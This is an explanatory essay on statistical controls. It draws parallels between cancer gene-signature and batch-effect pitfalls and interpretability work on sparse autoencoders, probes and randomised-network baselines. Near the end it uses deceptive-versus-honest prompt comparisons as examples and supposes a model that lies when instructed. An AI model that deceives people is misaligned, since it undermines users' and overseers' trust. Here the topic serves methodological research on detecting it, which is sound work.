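In many cancer studies, researchers examine a process such as wound healing in cells or animals, derive a signature for it (a set of genes whose combined expression serves as a marker), and show that the signature predicts patients' survival. They then conclude that the process matters in human cancer. Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011) questioned this conclusion in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*. They point out that, by the same logic, television sets would prolong life, because people live longer in countries where households own more of them, even though national wealth explains the link.

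Venet and colleagues tested three signatures with no plausible connection to cancer on 295 breast cancer patients from the Netherlands. One came from the blood cells of people who had laughed after a meal, and another from the brains of mice that had suffered "social defeat" by other mice. The third distinguished skin cells called fibroblasts by their location on the body. For each signature, they computed the first principal component of its genes and split the patients at the median. All three signatures produced groups with significantly different survival.

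The researchers then tested 1,890 gene sets from a public collection that covers all of biomedicine, and 67% predicted survival with a p-value below 0.05. Among random gene sets of the same sizes, the share was higher, at 77%, and 30% had a p-value below 0.00001.

Venet and colleagues tested whether published breast cancer signatures were more strongly associated with survival than random ones. They compared each of 47 signatures with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. Forty-two of the 47 were associated with survival, but 11 had a weaker association than the median random set, and only about 40% outperformed at least 95% of their random sets. More than 90% of random sets with over 100 genes were significantly associated with survival, as were all 1,000 at each of the two largest sizes, 714 and 1,345 genes.

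### The proliferation index

Most of this came from proliferation, the rate at which a tumour's cells divide. Doctors have used proliferation to predict breast cancer outcomes for decades, and dividing cells express thousands of specific genes. To measure it, Venet and colleagues started with PCNA, a protein that helps cells copy their DNA. They selected the 131 genes whose expression best matched that of PCNA across 36 healthy tissues, and used their median expression as the index. They chose the genes without using tumours or survival data, so this was not double dipping.

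They then used a straight-line fit to remove the part of each gene's expression that could be predicted from the index. Most published signatures lost most of their association with survival, although a few remained strong. When the researchers shuffled the index among patients before making the same adjustment, the associations persisted, so the adjustment had not simply damaged the data. Across the published signatures, correlation with the index accounted for about 90% of the variation in how strongly they predicted survival.

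Other researchers had tried to exclude proliferation by deleting known cell-cycle genes from their signatures. This doesn't work, because 58% of all the genes on the array correlated significantly with the index. Many of these correlations may be weak, since 0.11 is enough for a p-value of 0.05 with 295 patients. But combining many genes turns weak correlations into a strong one. If each gene has correlation $r$ with proliferation and the genes are otherwise unrelated, the average of $n$ genes has correlation

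$$r_n = \frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2 + (1-r^2)/n}}$$

With $r = 0.2$, this gives 0.54 for ten genes and 0.90 for 100. A principal component can also combine genes that become less active as proliferation rises, by giving them negative weights. This explains why large random signatures nearly always predict survival, and why a signature can measure proliferation without containing any cell-cycle genes. When Venet and colleagues deleted the cell-cycle genes from one published set of stem-cell genes, the remaining genes were still far more correlated with the index than genes in general.

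The signatures can still be useful to doctors, who need accurate predictions and can get them from a measure of proliferation. Venet and colleagues also stress that they haven't shown that proliferation drives breast cancer. Their result undermines the inference that a process matters in human cancer because its signature predicts survival.

### Direction and new patients

Liu, Egan and Zacksenhaus (2013), in *A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*, objected that Venet and colleagues made it too easy for random signatures to succeed by accepting an association with survival in either direction. A real signature has an expected direction; if it measures an aggressive process, high values should go with worse survival. Liu and colleagues estimated that requiring the right direction would halve the number of random signatures that succeed, and halve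 it again for signatures that combine genes expected to rise with genes expected to fall.

Even with both reductions, about 19% of the random signatures would pass. If there were no association with survival, only 2.5% would pass in a given direction.

They also objected that a valid signature must work in several cohorts (separate groups of patients). They retested the social defeat signature and found hazard ratios of about 0.8, 1.2 and 1.1, compared with 2.4 in the Dutch cohort. (A hazard ratio compares the death or relapse rates of two groups, and 1 means no difference.) The retest is weak evidence about breast cancer in general, because all its patients had HER2-positive tumours. According to Venet and colleagues, proliferation predicts outcome mainly in patients with oestrogen-receptor-positive tumours, a group that only partly overlaps with the HER2-positive one.

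Venet and colleagues also repeated their main comparison in a second cohort and with relapse as the outcome. In these analyses, 29–35% of the published signatures beat the best 5% of random ones, slightly fewer than before.

New cohorts are good at exposing overfitting. Liu and colleagues describe signatures that a computer optimised to hazard ratios above 20 on one cohort but that predicted nothing in others. A random signature that measures proliferation, however, will keep working in new cohorts wherever proliferation predicts survival. Liu and colleagues accept the need for random comparisons, and their guideline requires that fewer than 5% of 1,000 random signatures with the same composition do as well as the proposed one. Their own 17-gene signature came second in two of three such comparisons and twelfth in the other.

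Haider, Wang and colleagues (2014) made a more demanding comparison in *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma*. They had derived a 36-gene signature by selecting the most predictive combination from 225 candidate genes. To test it, they drew 225 genes at random, rather than just 36, more than five million times and put each set through the same selection procedure, so the random signatures had the same opportunity to fit the training data. Only 0.19% of them outperformed the real signature. This is strong evidence that the original candidates were better than arbitrary genes, although the real signature failed in one of its four validation cohorts.

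### Any association, or more than random sets?

*Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets* (Goeman and Bühlmann, 2007) distinguished two null hypotheses for a set of genes. The self-contained null hypothesis is that no gene in the set is associated with the outcome. Researchers usually test it by shuffling the outcomes among patients. The competitive null hypothesis is that the genes in the set are no more associated with the outcome than other genes are. Researchers often test it by drawing random sets of genes.

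A later reply to Venet and colleagues shows how easily these tests can be confused. In *Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer*, Saberi Ansar, Eslahchii and colleagues (2019) shuffled the patients' outcomes 1,000 times and concluded that 40 of 48 published signatures were significant. Venet and colleagues had also found that most published signatures were associated with survival, so this doesn't contradict their result. Shuffling outcomes breaks the link between proliferation and survival, so any signature that measures proliferation, probably including the laughter signature, will be more strongly associated with survival in the real data than in the shuffled data.

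Each approach has a weakness. *Integrative set enrichment testing for multiple omics platforms* notes that a single associated gene may be enough to reject the self-contained null hypothesis for an entire set. *A Biological Evaluation of Six Gene Set Analysis Methods* explains that the calculation with random gene sets treats genes as independent, a problem Goeman and Bühlmann identified.

Suppose a set contains 100 genes whose average correlation with each other is 0.1, and none is related to the outcome. By chance, their average association with the outcome will have a standard deviation about 3.3 times that for 100 uncorrelated genes. A one-sided comparison with random sets of uncorrelated genes, meant to give 5% false positives, would give about 31%. Outperforming random sets is therefore not enough, and a signature should also be associated with the outcome in new patients.

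### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Interpretability researchers can compare a trained network with an entirely random one. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs trained on Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to SAEs trained on random versions of the same models. In one version, random numbers with the same mean and variance replace the values in every weight matrix. A second version keeps the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, and randomizes the other weights in the same way. A third is the model before any training.

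As a control that should produce no interpretable latents, they also ran the trained model on noise, giving each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

A language model described each latent from the texts that activated it most. To score the latent, a language model then used the description to judge whether marked tokens had really activated it. At the largest model size, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the scores for the noise control were close to chance.

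The latents themselves were different. In random networks, they tended to respond to just one token or a few. One latent from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to "trainers", whether these were people at a tennis club or Asics shoes. Another, from a randomised version, responded to "Stark" in both "Starkville" and "Tony Stark". Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy

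$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the latent's activation that falls on token $t$, counted over the texts that activate it most. A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 3. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the latents became more abstract. It didn't in random networks. The average description score misses this difference because single-token latents are easy to describe.

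A random network can produce such latents because it still treats the same token in much the same way each time. Suppose a vector is a sum of a few directions, $\mathbf{x} = \sum_j a_j\mathbf{f}_j$. Multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$W\mathbf{x} = \sum_j a_j\,(W\mathbf{f}_j)$$

The directions change, but the few non-zero coefficients $a_j$ stay the same, so an SAE can still find them. A real network also has nonlinear steps. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks preserve sparse structure despite these steps and may even add to it. They did not determine which effect matters more in language models.

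The problem isn't universal. Scores for random networks were relatively low in the smaller Pythia models. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work where description scores distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers, and where SAEs extracted considerably more from trained chess networks than from random ones. They conclude that a high average score can't establish that SAEs find learned features, not that SAEs fail to find them.

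### Random dictionaries

One can also keep the trained network and randomise part of the SAE. This is closer to drawing random gene sets, because the activation matrix stays the same. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this mainly for a layer of Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs with 73,728 latents. In one baseline, the latents' directions were random and stayed fixed while the rest of the SAE was trained. In another, the encoder vectors were random and fixed. A third let the directions change during training, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

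Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs on standard measures, but the closest matches mostly come from the third baseline, which is not very random. Its limit on how far directions can move from their starting points still lets a direction reach a cosine of 0.6 with whatever direction training pushes it towards, whereas two random directions in this layer typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Good results from this baseline therefore show that an SAE can work well without moving far from its starting point, not that random directions are just as good.

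Results against the stricter baselines are more mixed. In one comparison, the trained SAE explained 85% of the variance in the activations, while fixed random directions explained 58% and a random encoder explained 60%. Random directions were also worse for editing one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, scoring 0.57–0.62 against the trained SAE's 0.72–0.74.

But the single latent that best identified a concept, such as a positive review, had an accuracy of 0.70 in both the trained SAE and the version with fixed random directions, and 0.65 in the version with a random encoder. Chance is 0.50. Among 73,728 latents, some will match almost any concept fairly well, so finding one is little evidence that the SAE has learned that concept.

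Reconstruction can also mislead on its own. Korznikov and colleagues trained four kinds of SAE on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions.

### Control tasks for probes

Probes need a different comparison because a flexible probe may learn a task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving the probe a second, meaningless task. For part-of-speech tagging, the researcher assigns each distinct word a random tag, so "walk" might be labeled an adverb throughout the training and test data. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

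A probe that memorises a tag for each word will do well on both tasks and so have low selectivity. On part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy.

The method assumes that the activations contain nothing that helps the probe predict the random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its probe, which works by prompting the language model, reached 74% on random tags and 94% on real ones. Those scores would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the same paper suggested otherwise. Activations usually reveal which word the model is reading, and the word determines its random tag. High accuracy on the control task can therefore come from information in the activations as well as from memorisation by the probe.

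A control task is more useful when it targets a particular alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would produce the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. One control gave all activations at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. Another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate. Position alone can't explain the probes' performance, because all 50 probes at the main layers beat this second control. The average margin was 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

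### A test against randomised networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with random networks into a formal test. Its opening example uses BERT, an older Google language model, with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. Some principal components correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe did better than chance. The correlations were weak and would probably not be significant after correcting for multiple tests. A probe can do better than chance here because "wonderful" and "terrible" have different vectors even in a random network.

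To run the test, a researcher chooses a measure of success $T$, such as a probe's accuracy, and computes it for the trained network. The researcher then creates $B$ randomised networks, repeats the whole analysis on each one, and calculates

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

where $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the result for the trained network and $T_b$ the result for randomised network $b$. The 1 in the numerator counts the trained network itself. If it were no different from the others, each of the $B+1$ networks would be equally likely to have the highest score. With 100 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

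*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three kinds of probe, with 100 randomised networks for each. Probes for the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences beat random guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but they were not significantly better than probes on randomised networks at any layer. At a threshold of 0.05, this means at least five of the 100 randomised networks did as well as the trained one at each layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers.

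The third experiment used a small Pythia model to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. This fell to 38% after the randomised layers, while the trained layers did slightly better than the randomised ones at first and clearly better by the final layer. The model's layers had therefore learned something about geography, but much of the information a probe could recover was already in the embeddings.

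The test needs a lot of computation when the search is large. Passing a Bonferroni correction takes at least 239 randomised networks for 12 layers and more than 655,000 for 32,768 latents. Fewer networks are needed if researchers record the highest score among all the latents in each network and compare only those maxima, because this is a single test and needs no further correction. Even so, each SAE in the experiments of Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor. At that rate, 19 randomised networks, the minimum for a p-value of 0.05, would take nine and a half days.

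### What each comparison rules out

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several other random comparisons, which answer different questions:

| Comparison | What stays the same | Explanation ruled out if the real result is clearly better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shuffled labels | The network and its activations | Chance, or a probe that fits noise |
| Randomly rotated activations | All lengths and angles | Any set of axes would do as well as the network's own units |
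| All weights random | The architecture and the text | The architecture and the text are enough |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | The above, plus the learned token vectors | The token vectors are enough |
| One block of layers random | All the other learned weights | What that block learned doesn't matter |
| Partly trained network | The architecture and early training | The result was already there at that stage |

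Shuffling labels, like shuffling patient outcomes, tests whether there is any association. The probe on random BERT would probably pass this test, since the activations do contain some information about sentiment. If several tokens share a document's label, the researcher should shuffle labels between documents rather than tokens, to avoid pseudoreplication.

Rotating the activations is useless as a check on a linear probe, because the probe can get exactly the same accuracy by rotating its weights. For weights $\mathbf{w}$, activations $\mathbf{x}$ and any rotation $R$, $(R\mathbf{w})\cdot(R\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$. An SAE can adapt in the same way. But rotation is a good test of claims about single units, such as "unit 1,205 responds to French text", because it replaces every unit with a mixture of all of them.

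Randomising one block gives the later layers activations unlike any they received in training. A worse result may therefore mean that the block had learned something relevant, or merely that randomising it disrupted the later layers.

The scale of the random weights matters too. Heap and colleagues found that networks whose random weights had the same means and variances as the trained weights resembled the trained network more than the untrained network did. A trained network might therefore score higher than its untrained version partly because its weights are larger. Matching the scale of the random weights to that of the trained weights removes this explanation.

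### Structure already in the text

Comparing a trained network with a random one measures how much the trained network adds. The random network also receives real text and passes on much of its structure, so a trained network could fail the test even though its activations contain exactly what the researcher claims. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this point for parts of speech. The layers that failed the test still contained information about parts of speech, much of which was already in the token embeddings.

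A probe can be useful for detecting spam even if it would work as well on a random network, just as a doctor can use a gene signature that predicts survival even if random genes would predict it as well. But the comparison with a random network matters a great deal to the claim that a model has learned to represent sentiment. Like proliferation in breast cancer, the information in the text is real and useful, but so widespread that we learn little about a particular component by finding it there.

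Even if a probe scores no better on a trained network than on a random one, the trained network may still use the information. The probe could score equally well on a random network that only passes on the difference between "wonderful" and "terrible" and on a trained network that uses this difference to predict the next word.

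## Batch effects and other confounders

Proliferation made irrelevant gene signatures look important in breast cancer because it affects thousands of genes and also predicts survival. It is a confounder, a variable that can produce an association between the measured component and the property of interest because it is related to both. Laboratories create confounders too. If a team processes its tumours on Monday and its healthy tissue on Tuesday, any change in lab conditions between the two days will look like a difference between the two tissues, however many samples there are. Interpretability researchers have the same problem when their deceptive prompts and honest prompts are formatted differently.

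### How a batch shifts thousands of genes

A batch is a group of samples that a laboratory processes together, and a batch effect is variation caused by how or when they were processed. *Removing Batch Effects in Analysis of Expression Microarray Data* (Chen, Grennan and colleagues, 2011) explains that batches were almost unavoidable because most microarray systems could handle fewer than 24 samples at a time. Differences in technicians, reagent lots, room temperature and ozone in the air can affect the results.

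These conditions affect every gene in a sample, but not equally. For example, a slightly warmer wash removes more weakly bound RNA, so genes whose RNA binds weakly look less active in every sample washed that day. Rescaling each sample as a whole can't undo this, because the measurements shift by different amounts for different genes. In one bladder cancer study, the healthy samples still clustered perfectly by processing date after such rescaling.

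Batch effects can be larger than biological differences. Chen and colleagues analysed brain tissue from 62 people, with each person's sample measured in three laboratories. In the leading principal components, the laboratory accounted for 42% of the variation and the date for another 7%. The largest other factor, the time between death and tissue collection, accounted for 9%.

A 2010 survey of nine public datasets, covering gene expression, proteins and DNA, found batch effects in all of them. Depending on the dataset, between 32% and 99.5% of the measured features were significantly associated with the processing date or group. Some of these associations may be biological, since date and outcome were correlated in several datasets. Still, in four of the six datasets that allowed the comparison, the closest match between a leading principal component and the date or group was stronger than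 the closest match with the biological outcome.

Dates are also only a proxy for the real causes of batch effects. In DNA sequencing data from the 1000 Genomes Project, 32% of features were associated with the date, but 73% with the second principal component. Only 17% were associated with the biological outcome, so an unrecorded factor was probably affecting the measurements.

One of the nine datasets came from a study that claimed to detect ovarian cancer from proteins in the blood. Samples from women with cancer and women without it were processed in separate groups. A commercial test based on this work was already being advertised when other researchers objected, and the US Food and Drug Administration blocked its use pending further validation.

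### Gene expression in Europeans and Asians

In 2007, Richard Spielman, Vivian Cheung and colleagues reported that 1,097 of 4,197 genes (26%) differed in expression between cultured immune cells from people of European and Asian descent. Akey, Biswas and colleagues (2007), in *On the design and analysis of gene expression studies in human populations*, reanalysed the data using the q-value method to estimate the share of true null hypotheses. They found that at least 78% of the genes differed, which seemed implausibly high. Their own smaller study, comparing Europeans and Africans, had given 17%. When they cut the Spielman data down to the size of that study, the estimate still averaged 43%.

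The raw files contained the dates. The laboratory had processed most of the European samples in 2003 and 2004, and all of the Asian samples in 2005 and 2006. Akey and colleagues then ran three more comparisons:

| Comparison | Estimated share of genes that differ |
| --- | --- |
| Europeans and Asians | 78% |
| Processing years | 94% |
| Europeans and Asians, adjusted for year | 0% |
| Processing years, Europeans only | 79% |

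The last row is the most informative, because ancestry can't explain differences among Europeans processed in different years. Year and population overlapped almost completely, so adjusting for one also removed the effect of the other. The 0% therefore doesn't mean the populations have the same gene expression.

In their reply, Spielman and Cheung accepted that the two were confounded. They had stated in their paper that they randomised the processing of the cells by population, but now wrote that "this was not actually done". They still maintained that their results were accurate, citing another group's study that had confirmed them. They also pointed to genes for which known genetic variants, more common in one population, could largely explain the differences in expression. Such a variant is better evidence if it also affects the gene's expression among people whose samples were processed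 in the same year.

Similar overlaps between batch and the groups being compared still occur. *Quantitative trait loci mapping of gene expression and chromatin accessibility* compares skin cells from people of Latin American and European ancestry. The first principal component of chromatin accessibility, a measure of how open the DNA is, explained 72.7% of the variance and seemed to be related to ancestry, but the relation was no longer significant after adjustment for batch year.

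### Mouse and human tissues

Biologists had long thought that a mouse heart and a human heart express similar genes. In 2014, members of the Mouse ENCODE consortium reported instead that gene expression in the mouse heart was more like that in the mouse brain or liver than that in the human heart (Madhusoodanan, *Batch Effect Behind Species-Specific Results?*). If this were right, mice would be a poorer guide to human disease than researchers had assumed.

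Gilad and Mizrahi-Man (2015), in *A reanalysis of mouse ENCODE comparative gene expression data*, worked out how the 26 samples, from 13 tissues each in human and mouse, had been sequenced. They used the labels in the raw files, which give the machine, run and position on the machine for every read. The samples had been sequenced in five batches, two with only human samples, two with only mouse samples and one with both. The human-only batches contained nearly the same tissues as the mouse-only batches.

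Gilad and Mizrahi-Man also found that samples clustered by species before correction for batch and by tissue afterward. None of the first five principal components, which together accounted for 56% of the variance, separated the species, but the sixth did. Other choices in the analysis made little difference.

This doesn't establish that tissue matters more than species. Only the mixed batch allows a direct comparison of the species under the same conditions, and the correction probably removed much of the real difference between them. Gilad and Mizrahi-Man accept this and call the consortium's conclusions "unwarranted, not wrong". They also admit that they found clustering by tissue more intuitive and would have accepted an analysis more readily if it had shown that. Vence reports in *Week in Review* that Michael Snyder, one of the original researchers, was not convinced that the reanalysis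 affected his team's results.

### ComBat and surrogate variables

The best-known correction for recorded batches is ComBat, which Evan Johnson, Cheng Li and Ariel Rabinovic published in 2007. Let $x_{ij}$ be the expression of gene $i$ in sample $j$, which belongs to batch $b$. ComBat assumes that

$$x_{ij} = \mu_i + f_i(y_j) + a_{ib} + s_{ib}\,e_{ij}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the gene's baseline, $y_j$ is the variable of interest (such as whether the sample is a tumour), and $f_i$ describes how the gene responds to it. The batch shifts the gene's measured expression by $a_{ib}$ and multiplies its noise $e_{ij}$ by $s_{ib}$. ComBat estimates both effects, then subtracts the shift and removes the scaling.

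If a batch has only three samples, each gene's estimated shift is mostly noise. ComBat therefore pulls each gene's estimate towards the average for all genes in the batch. Chen and colleagues compared ComBat with five other programs and found that it did best by most measures and that its advantage was larger when batches were small.

Surrogate variable analysis, or SVA, is for causes that nobody recorded. Leek and Storey (2007), in *Capturing Heterogeneity in Gene Expression Studies by Surrogate Variable Analysis*, start from the model

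$$x_{ij} = \mu_i + f_i(y_j) + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\gamma_{li}\,g_{lj} + e_{ij}$$

where $g_{lj}$ is the value of hidden factor $l$ in sample $j$, and $\gamma_{li}$ is its effect on gene $i$. The hidden factors could be room temperature, a patient's age or anything else that affects many genes. It isn't possible to identify them individually, for the same reason that eigengenes with equal singular values can be rotated. But the correction needs only their combined contribution, so any set of patterns that spans the same space will do.

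To find these patterns, SVA subtracts the estimated effect of the variable of interest from every gene and applies singular value decomposition to what is left. It keeps the eigengenes that explain more variance than they would if each gene's values were shuffled among the samples. For each one, it selects the genes that follow the pattern and computes a new eigengene from their original values. It uses the original values because a hidden factor may be correlated with the variable of interest, and the subtraction would have removed the part they share. The new eigengenes, called surrogate variables, then go into the statistical model alongside the variable of interest.

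Leek and Storey tested SVA on kidney tissue from 133 patients without telling the software which part of the kidney each sample came from. The main surrogate variable had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual part of the kidney. In simulations with one hidden factor, the average correlation was 0.95.

Their simulations also showed that randomisation doesn't fully protect a single study. Even when researchers assign samples to batches at random, most of the tumours can end up in one batch by chance. This imbalance affects every gene sensitive to the batch, so thousands of p-values can be too small together. The errors would average out over many repetitions of the study, but researchers usually run it only once.

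### When correction makes things worse

SVA preserves only the effects that the researcher lists in advance. Jaffe, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Practical impacts of genomic data “cleaning” on biological discovery*, applied it to stem cells undergoing different treatments and listed only the treatment. They removed the 27 surrogate variables that SVA identified, which made the treatment effects much clearer but also erased the difference between male and female cells in *RPS4Y1*, a gene on the Y chromosome whose measured expression had been more than 256 times higher in male cells. Listing sex as a variable of interest preserved the difference. Data cleaned for one question are therefore unsuitable for open-ended exploration.

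Removing ordinary principal components is even riskier. In simulations in *svaseq* (Leek, 2014), it did worse than no correction because the component mixed the batch effect with the real difference between the groups. SVA did better, but its significance calculations were wrong when batch and group were correlated. A version of SVA that estimated the hidden factor only from control genes, which are known to be unaffected by the group, gave correct results even then.

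Correction can also create false confidence. Researchers often remove the batch effect first and then analyse the corrected table as though it had never had batches. Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, showed why this fails when the groups are spread unevenly across batches. If batch $b$ has $n_{bA}$ samples from group A and $n_{bB}$ from group B, the variance of the estimated group difference is $\sigma^2/\nu$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single measurement and

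$$\nu = \sum_b \frac{1}{1/n_{bA} + 1/n_{bB}}$$

A test that ignores batches uses $\nu_0 = 1/(1/n_A + 1/n_B)$ instead, where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the total sizes of the groups. This is larger than $\nu$ unless every batch has the same mix of groups, so the test overstates the precision. Collecting more samples in the same proportions doesn't fix this, because $\nu$ and $\nu_0$ grow by the same factor.

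Nygaard and colleagues took a worked example from the software manual for ComBat, replaced the data with random numbers and followed the instructions. The test statistics were too large, even though the data contained no real differences. They then reanalysed a comparison of a multiple sclerosis drug with its generic version, where some batches contained only one of the two drugs. At a false discovery rate of 5%, they found 2,011 differentially expressed genes when they corrected the data with ComBat before testing, but 11 when they included batch in the test itself.

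In *Letter to the Editor response* (2016), Immuneering, the company behind the original study, points out that the analysis with 11 genes also averaged repeated measurements of the same sample, so the batch correction may not account for the whole gap. This objection does not apply to the test with random numbers.

### Templates, sources and other confounders in activations

Differences in the text between groups can act like batch effects, even though running a network on a different day changes its activations by rounding error at most. For example, an opening instruction that appears in only one group can shift the activations at every later token, which can change thousands of SAE latents.

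| Confounder | How it can create a false difference | How to hold it constant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt template | The opening words affect all later tokens | Put every statement into every template |
| Text source | Web pages and mathematical solutions differ in topic and style | Take both groups from the same source |
| Length | A longer text gives a latent more chances to become active | Use texts with equally many tokens |
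| Token position | Early and late tokens have different activations | Compare tokens at the same positions |
| Particular words | A latent may respond to one word that is common in one group | Use the same words in both groups |
| Chat formatting | Markers that open or close a turn affect the activations | Use identical markers |

Text length can have a large effect even when a latent is unrelated to the property of interest. If a latent has an independent 1% chance of being active on each token, it will be active at least once in 47% of 64-token texts and 92% of 256-token texts.

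To see what an uneven template does, suppose a researcher compares 100 deceptive prompts with 100 honest ones. Deception changes a latent's average activation by $d$, and using template B instead of template A changes it by $t$. If 90% of the deceptive prompts and 10% of the honest ones use template B, the measured difference is

$$(d + 0.9\,t) - 0.1\,t = d + 0.8\,t$$

A latent that responds only to the template will therefore look like a deception latent, even on held-out prompts with the same imbalance.

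A regression that includes the template can separate the two effects, because each template still has ten prompts of the rarer kind, but the estimate is less precise. The formula from Nygaard and colleagues gives $\nu = 9 + 9 = 18$, compared with $\nu_0 = 50$, so the 200 prompts give only as much precision as 72 evenly divided ones. If the researcher instead subtracts the estimated template effect and then runs an ordinary test, the standard errors will be too small by a factor of 1.67, and about 24% of unrelated latents will have p-values below 0.05. In an SAE with 32,768 latents, that is roughly 7,900 false positives, about 130 of which would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction.

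If all the deceptive prompts use template B and all the honest ones use template A, the difference is $d + t$, and no correction can separate $d$ from $t$. A latent with $d = 1$ and $t = 0$ would give the same averages as one with $d = 0$ and $t = 1$. The European and Asian samples came close to this situation.

### Supposed reasoning latents

Several research groups have looked for reasoning latents in SAEs by comparing text in which a model reasons step by step with ordinary text. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether latents found this way respond to reasoning or to the words that usually come with it, such as "wait" and "let".

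They began with the usual method, selecting for each model and layer the 100 latents whose highest activations differed most, in standard deviations, between reasoning text and ordinary text. The reasoning text came from worked solutions to mathematical problems and from general questions with written reasoning, while the ordinary text came mostly from the web. They cut all the texts into pieces of 64 tokens, so length was not a confounder. But the two groups shared no sources, as in the example with 100% and 0%, so the comparison alone could not distinguish reasoning from style or topic.

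Next, they found the tokens on which each latent was most active and inserted a few of them into ordinary text in several ways, such as putting three at the start or scattering them throughout. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, 45–90% of the latents became significantly more active. In the 14 combinations that the paper reports in most detail, 23–66% had a large increase, of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

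The higher range is somewhat generous, because it counts increases as small as 0.2 standard deviations and takes the strongest result from several kinds of insertion. A latent that tracked reasoning might also respond a little to "therefore", which is usually a sign of reasoning. The large increases are harder to explain this way, since inserting three words into a web page doesn't add any reasoning to it.

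Ma and colleagues then examined 248 of the latents that had passed the insertion test. They showed Google's Gemini 3 Pro examples of text that activated each latent and asked it to guess what the latent responded to. Gemini then wrote text without reasoning that should activate the latent, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that began with "Okay, the biggest issue". It also reworded reasoning passages to stop them from activating the latent. Text without reasoning counted against the latent if its activation reached half of the highest seen on the original reasoning text. A reworded passage counted against it if its activation stayed below 5% of that maximum.

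None of the 248 latents met the criteria for a reasoning latent. The test is demanding, because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples and even a useful latent can make mistakes. Testing latents with a well-established meaning, such as one for French text, would indicate how often a good latent passes. The rewriting also has to preserve the reasoning, and it is difficult to judge whether it does. The results are still strong evidence that comparing reasoning text with web text is a poor way to find reasoning latents. As Ma and colleagues acknowledge, they don't rule out that the models represent reasoning across many latents together.

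The SAE's sparsity penalty may make the problem worse. In a simplified model with directions at right angles, the penalty shrinks every coefficient by a fixed amount and sets any smaller than that amount to zero. Suppose the word "wait" contributes a single coefficient of 1, while the reasoning has the same total strength but is spread over 100 directions, with coefficients of about 0.1 each. If the penalty removes 0.3, the word's coefficient falls to 0.7 and almost all of the reasoning's coefficients fall to zero. It is an open question whether real models spread reasoning out like this, and Ma and colleagues present the calculation only as motivation for their experiments.

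### Fixing the design

The safest remedy is a balanced design, in which the confounder has the same distribution in both groups. If half the deceptive prompts and half the honest ones use template B, the template adds the same amount to both averages and cancels out. Biologists can do this too, by dividing tumours and healthy samples equally among processing days. But they can't change the day after processing the samples, and there may be no tissue left to try again. When Akey and colleagues found the dates in the files, the only real solution was to measure new samples.

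An interpretability researcher can rerun the prompts, putting each of the 200 statements through both templates. This takes 400 short runs and gives the exact effect of the template on every statement. It also shows whether deception has the same effect in both templates. If it doesn't, the researcher should report the difference and not only the average.

Pairing can remove differences in wording as well. In the sentences "Paris is in France", "Rome is in Italy", "Paris is in Italy" and "Rome is in France", every word appears equally often in the two true sentences and the two false ones, so a latent that responds to a single word can't separate them. Pairs also make the comparison more precise. If a latent's activations on the two members of a pair have a correlation of 0.9, the difference between them has a tenth of the variance it would have for unrelated texts.

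Regression is more useful for text that researchers can't rewrite, such as records of real conversations. It can adjust only for confounders that someone has measured, and a simple version assumes that the template has the same effect on every prompt. SVA could in principle find unmeasured confounders in activations, but it might also remove a real property that the researcher forgot to list, as it removed sex from the stem cell data. Neutral prompts can serve the same purpose as control genes. Researchers can run them in both templates to estimate the template's effect without relying on any deceptive prompt.

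Some confounders are harder to remove because they help cause the behaviour. If a model lies only when instructed to, comparing its lies with its honest answers also compares prompts with and without the instruction. Researchers can avoid this by sampling many answers to the same prompt, but only if the model lies in some of them and tells the truth in others.

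## Naming a component after it has been found

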